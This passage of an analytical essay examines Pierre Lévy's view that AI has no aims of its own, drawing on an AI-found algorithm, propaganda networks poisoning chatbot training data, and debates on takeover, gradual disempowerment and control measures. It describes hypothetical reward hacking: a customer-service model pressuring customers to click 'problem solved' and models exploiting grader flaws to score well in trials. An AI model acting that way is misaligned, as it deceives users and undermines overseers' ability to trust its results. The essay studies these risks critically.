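| A–C | 3 | Reject, because A and C already have a connection through B |
| C–D | 4 | Accept; all four towns now have a connection, at a total cost of 7 |
| B–D | 5 | Reject |

This old method always finds the cheapest network, but it has to sort the links by cost, and in general sorting takes work that grows somewhat faster than the number of links. Computer scientists wanted a linear-time method, one whose work grows only in proportion to the number of links. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found one that relies on random choices. Until Khanna, Putterman and Song's paper, no one knew whether a method without random choices could do as well.

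The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson relates in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026). The AI, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, worked "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and the researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result. Licklider had expected people to supply the hypotheses and computers to do the routine work between decisions. Here the computer supplied the hypotheses and people did much of the remaining work, though they still judged the result.

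This case is consistent with Lévy's claim about origins, since the model learned from decades of human work on algorithms. But it contradicts his claim that neural networks cannot generalise beyond their training data, because no earlier paper contained the model's solution, which the researchers checked and found correct. The case is also hard to reconcile with the theory of signs. A reader may be needed to appreciate an algorithm, but interpretation cannot make a slow algorithm run in linear time.

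Lévy could answer that the algorithm is now part of humanity's shared knowledge, so the AI has augmented human intelligence and not surpassed it. That is true, but he could say the same of any machine's discovery, however far beyond human ability. His answer therefore gives no reason to think that machines won't surpass people.

Ordinary software work gives Lévy more support. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..."). AI nevertheless wrote most of the company's production code. The need for human involvement fits his observation in June 2025 that AI systems mostly assist people in practice.

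The two cases probably differ partly because of the tasks. The spanning-tree problem defines exactly what counts as a solution. A change to a company's software has to suit other programs, future plans and colleagues' preferences, much of which nobody has written down. The 88 per cent figure also doesn't measure how much help each change needed, and a one-line correction may count the same as a day of joint work. Even so, roughly one change in eight needed no human steering or contribution, so AI at DeepMind does sometimes operate on its own, though this is still the exception.

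### Aims of its own

The most important claim in Lévy's argument for safety purposes is that machines have no aims of their own. An AI system that works alone for a week is much less worrying if it does exactly what people asked for than if it does something else. Yet Lévy argues for this claim less than for any other. In 2015 he simply asserted it. In November 2025 he included purpose in a list of things that AI lacks, and in May 2026 he expressed doubts about an autonomous will in one sentence, then suspended judgement.

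The 2023 definition of intelligence comes closest to an argument. If only a Self that maintains itself can have aims, and machines are not such Selves, then machines have no aims. The first premise is doubtful. A chess program steers towards checkmate and blocks its opponent's plans, although it does not maintain itself. Its programmers gave it that aim, so it is not autonomous in purpose, but training can also produce an aim that nobody chose.

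Suppose a company trains a customer-service model by rewarding it whenever a customer clicks "problem solved". The company wants problems solved, but the model might learn to get clicks instead, for example by pressing customers to click before they have checked whether the fix works. Nobody would have given it that aim, and it could pursue it without feelings or an inner life. Whether real models behave this way has to be tested in experiments on reward-seeking and can't be settled in advance by a theory of signs.

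Lévy himself defends the phrase "artificial person" by pointing out that the law already recognises persons without consciousness. Companies are the familiar example. A company may pursue a larger market share for fifty years while all its staff and owners change, sometimes against the wishes of most employees. Lévy could object that a company acts only through people, who can refuse. That difference is real, but it is little reassurance about software agents, which may act without anyone in between who could refuse.

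Suspending judgement about an AI system's consciousness is reasonable, since outsiders cannot observe it, but suspending judgement about its aims is much less so. Researchers can gather evidence of aims by watching what the system does when its instructions conflict, when it has a chance to cheat, or when it appears to be unobserved, although they may misread the results.

Lévy's best reply would be to concede that AI can operate alone and defend only his claim about purpose. He has some basis for this, because in 2023 he defined a machine as something that operates "by itself" and included windmills among his examples. A windmill can grind all night without a miller, but it does not decide to make flour. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra presumably had no interest of its own in spanning trees. People cared about the problem, developed the mathematics around it, and will decide what to do with the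 answer. Calling the system autonomous would draw attention away from these people and from the company that owns the model. Lévy made a similar point in 2015, saying that fear of machines taking power is a subtle way to refuse responsibility.

This reply would preserve what is most useful in Lévy's position, but it would considerably weaken his claim, from "autonomous AI is a fiction" to "AI systems have not so far acquired purposes of their own". The weaker claim may be true of most systems in use today, but Lévy could no longer derive it from the human origin of the training data or from the nature of signs. He would have to look at how trained systems behave.

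## What does Lévy's view offer to debates on AI safety, and what does it leave out?

People who work on AI safety try to prevent AI from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Much of the field concerns alignment, which means making a system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. Lévy writes mostly about the people who use AI and supply its data. His remarks on ethics are scattered through essays and interviews and do not form a theory of safety.

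In his November 2025 essay for INTLEKT, Lévy approves of safeguards against bias, misuse and false answers, but says ethics should also consider good uses and favourable directions of development. A school that bans pupils from handing in essays written by a chatbot, for instance, still has to decide how a chatbot could help them learn. Lévy chooses this emphasis because, as he said in June 2025, journalists, politicians and teachers have been denouncing the dangers of computing for more than thirty years, and adding his "lamentations" to theirs would not be very useful.

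### Who is responsible?

When the interviewer asked who should be held responsible for biased AI, Lévy listed four influences on what a model produces. Engineers choose the algorithms. The training data carries the prejudices of the people who wrote it. Companies use human feedback on the model's answers to correct its tendencies or accentuate them. Finally, the user writes the instructions. He concluded that many people share the responsibility, but that it lies mainly with users, "as with any technique".

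Other techniques do not support that conclusion. A driver is responsible for speeding, but the manufacturer is responsible for brakes that fail, because the driver cannot redesign them. Users of AI have little control over three of Lévy's four influences. Lévy also acknowledges that these systems are complex and opaque, which is why he calls regulation "probably necessary" but difficult, though he does not say what regulators should require.

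By December 2025 Lévy had shifted his emphasis to the people who produce the data. In INTLEKT's *AI is at the Heart of the New Communication Ecosystem*, a conference talk, he argues that too many discussions of AI ethics forget this group, "which is now society as a whole". Anyone who posts an article, podcast or video may be helping to train a model. He thinks journalists, teachers, researchers and producers of official websites carry more responsibility than others because models give their texts more weight. The education writer Stephen Downes quoted this argument and called it the heart of his own thinking on the subject.

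Lévy is also concerned that American and Chinese "digital oligarchies" hold the computing power behind AI. But when he asked in June 2025 how anyone could oppose the power of the big companies' data centres, he said only that the question was easier to ask than to answer. Halpin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence*, draws a more political conclusion from the same tradition. He argues that the aim of AI is to preserve existing power relations by managing people, and he presents collective intelligence, which he traces to Licklider and Engelbart, as an alternative that would serve humanity instead of a technocratic elite. Lévy holds users mainly responsible, which puts most of the burden on people who have little power over the oligarchies.

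His main remedy is education. In INTLEKT's *Humanism and artificial intelligence*, a talk from October 2025, he warns that language models will manipulate and mislead the ignorant, whereas people who know more can master them. In March 2026, he suggested to secondary school teachers that teams of pupils compete to find the most factual errors in an AI-written essay, or have a model play devil's advocate in a debate. He also advised teachers to mark how well pupils question and correct the model, since the model can produce the finished text by itself.

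These exercises would probably make pupils harder to fool on subjects they know. They help less when people turn to AI because they don't understand a subject. A history student may notice a wrong date, but a patient who asks about a rare disease lacks the specialist knowledge needed to check the answer.

Lévy does not turn these views into safety measures. The measures in the right-hand column below are inferences from his positions.

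| Lévy's position | A measure that would follow from it |
|---|---|
| Ethics includes good uses | Test whether people become better at a task by using a model, as well as whether the model refuses dangerous requests |
| Everyone who produces data shares responsibility | Record where training text comes from, so that developers can trace a false answer to its source |
| Users are the main responsible parties | Show users the sources behind an answer and give them a practical way to override it |
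| A few companies hold the computing power | Fund public computing centres and give outside testers access to the companies' models |

### The circuit of people, data and models

Lévy's emphasis on data producers follows from his picture of AI as a closed circuit. People create information, which becomes digital data. Models train on that data, and people use the models to create more information. Suppose a local historian puts the wrong date for a bridge on a website. A model learns the date, a tourist office asks the model and prints the answer in an online brochure, and the next model trains on two sources that appear to agree.

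Copying alone does not make a falsehood more common, however. If 10 per cent of the texts about the bridge give the wrong date, and new texts repeat the old ones in proportion, the share stays at 10 per cent. If people who check the archives write half of the new texts, only 5 per cent of the new texts will be wrong. The share grows when somebody keeps adding the error or when models repeat it disproportionately. This calculation supports Lévy's interest in education and explains why he worries about propagandists who publish on an industrial scale.

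His main example is Pravda, a pro-Russian network of more than 150 websites, formerly known as Portal Kombat. By his figures, it publishes 20,270 articles every 48 hours, or roughly 3.6 million a year, in dozens of languages and with almost no human labour. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the sites collect material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies rather than writing original articles. Few people read them. Lévy says their purpose is to supply training data for AI and so manipulate the people who use it. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, calls this tactic "LLM grooming".

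Developers may collect the articles from the web as training data, or a chatbot may find them when it searches the web to answer a question. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, quotes him in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

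NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5 per cent of their answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2 per cent, and gave no clear verdict in 18.2 per cent.

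Academic researchers who audited four chatbots later in 2025 found much lower rates. Five per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the source was doubtful. The two audits used different claims, prompts and models, so the lower rates do not show that chatbots improved. Both samples were small and focused on claims likely to produce bad answers, so their rates do not apply to ordinary conversations.

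The academic researchers attributed most of the failures to data voids, subjects that few reliable sources cover. This explanation fits the network's size. If its articles average 500 words, it publishes about 1.8 billion words a year, whereas large models train on trillions. Pravda could hardly outweigh all the other sources on the causes of the First World War, but a few dozen copies of an invented story about a Ukrainian village might be all that a search finds. An article in Lawfare accepts that data voids cause some failures without anyone targeting AI, but attributes others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems.

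Lévy overstates his case when he says that repetition works "perfectly" on machine learning. Even in NewsGuard's test, the chatbots rejected the false claims more often than they repeated them. He also misreports another figure in the same talk, writing that a BBC investigation found AI producing fake news in 45 per cent of cases. The study, by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers, and many of the problems concerned sources. About 20 per cent of the answers had major accuracy problems.

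The evidence on data voids still supports Lévy's wider point about responsibility. If chatbots repeat propaganda mostly where reliable writing is scarce, a journalist or researcher who publishes a careful account of a neglected subject improves later chatbots' answers about it.

### Aims that come from training

Lévy's 2026 essays do not discuss AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe. In the May essay for INTLEKT, he names crime, propaganda and surveillance as obvious threats, and suggests that cultural dangers may be graver because they are insidious. By these he means endless minor variations on the same ideas, submission to fashion and herd thinking. In the later *Reading the Present*, he objects to interpretations of history that see only a promise of salvation or a threat of apocalypse. His 2023 podcast interview with Anastasopoulou, in *Pierre Lévy : Is Artificial Intelligence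 a tool or a threat?*, also seems to leave out loss of control, since Anastasopoulou's list of its subjects includes fear of technology and the conduct of wars but does not mention it.

The circuit helps explain this omission, because it traces a model's faults to its data. Companies also train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or program grades the attempt, and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Lévy mentions human feedback only as a way to correct or accentuate tendencies that come from the data. But scoring can also create tendencies, even if every text the model trained on was accurate. For example, a customer-service model can learn to seek clicks instead of solving problems.

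It is usually hard to tell whether training has made a model pursue good work or high scores, because the same answer tends to achieve both. Researchers could separate the two by teaching a model, for example, that its users want short answers but its grader rewards long ones, and then seeing which it writes. If they repeated the test on versions from different stages of a single training run, and the later versions wrote long answers more often, the training would be the likely cause.

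We cannot tell from Lévy's description of AI as "still only a tool" what the result of such a test would be. In INTLEKT's *A meditation on consciousness* (2025), he observes that machines do not strive to survive as animals do. But seeking reward does not require a survival instinct.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take control away from people. One reason for concern is that a model trained to get high scores may learn to exploit flaws in the grading instead of helping anyone.

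A takeover would require much more than that. A system would have to pursue high scores across many situations, gain by taking control away from people, and be able to do so before anyone stopped it. But Lévy's account gives no reason to rule this out, because a system could meet all these conditions without being conscious or independent of human work.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People may also give up control voluntarily, one decision at a time. Stockman argues that even the partnership Licklider wanted carries this risk. Her example is a Microsoft training module for recruiters, which suggests that the company's Copilot assistant can write a job description, draft the interview questions, analyse the applications and recommend candidates. A person still makes the appointment, but the software has influenced all the information that person relies on. She recalls that Norbert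 Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned against shifting responsibility to a machine that people cannot fully understand but presume to be objective.

Stockman shares Lévy's faith in education, but she also demands rigorous governance and asks technology companies to accept responsibility. She insists that people should consider not using AI. Someone who wants a fitness plan, for example, might consult a book instead of a chatbot because of the energy the chatbot uses. Lévy calls the rejection of AI a "short-sighted reflex of fear". That may be fair to people who refuse all AI, but it does not answer Stockman's case for refusing particular uses.

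In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the concern from one office to a whole society. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI takes over more of these roles because it is cheaper or better, institutions will have less reason to respond to people. A government that taxes wages loses revenue when workers strike, but one funded mainly by taxes on automated companies could ignore the strike.

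The losses could reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to influence politicians and the media, which would make it harder for voters to pass laws that protect them. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose their influence this way, even if no AI system plotted against them.

Their social focus is close to Lévy's, although he does not make the comparison. Lévy also sees AI as part of a system of institutions, memory and communication, but he expects people to keep their place in it. In June 2025 he said he did not believe "for a second" in the end of work, because mechanics replaced farriers and plumbers replaced water carriers. In those cases a machine took over one skill and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues argue about AI that could also do the new jobs, so the precedents count against their argument only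 if there is still valuable work that AI cannot do or that people insist on having humans do.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument also has a weak point, which is that people can have political influence without doing much paid work. Governments court pensioners, for example, because they vote. Citizens might likewise keep their influence through elections and ownership after AI had taken most jobs, and they could use AI to understand proposed laws or organise campaigns. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that votes and property depend on institutions that could decay. The central disagreement is whether legal rights can survive for long without economic bargaining power. The example of pensioners does not settle it, because they live in societies that still depend on other people's work.

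### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a more optimistic view in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations must change their procedures, rules and training before they can make full use of an invention. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. This agrees with Lévy's conclusion, but their arguments concern companies and institutions and do not rely on a theory of signs or consciousness.

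Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why making the model safe is not enough. A model that writes a polite email with a link may lack the information to distinguish a shoe advertisement from an attempt to steal passwords, so email filters and web browsers have to provide much of the protection. To guard against accidents, they recommend monitoring, audits, fail-safes and strict limits on what a system may access. For example, a company could let an AI agent prepare payments but require an employee to release them. Lévy does not propose such controls, though they would suit his view that responsibility belongs to people.

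They doubt that a badly misaligned system would get much power, because a company would first try it on less important tasks and notice its failures. This is a reasonable account of how careful companies introduce machinery. But it holds only if trials reveal how a system will behave later, and a model that has learned to please graders may do especially well in trials. Competition may also tempt companies to shorten the trials.

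The two later clarified their position in "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology", published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025. They wrote it with several of the people who wrote "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid progress. Both sides agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if a strong form of AGI arrived in the near future, that alignment remains unsolved, and that AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems. Lévy, by contrast, expects robotic agents to share control of the world's connected machinery, and he sets no conditions they should meet first.
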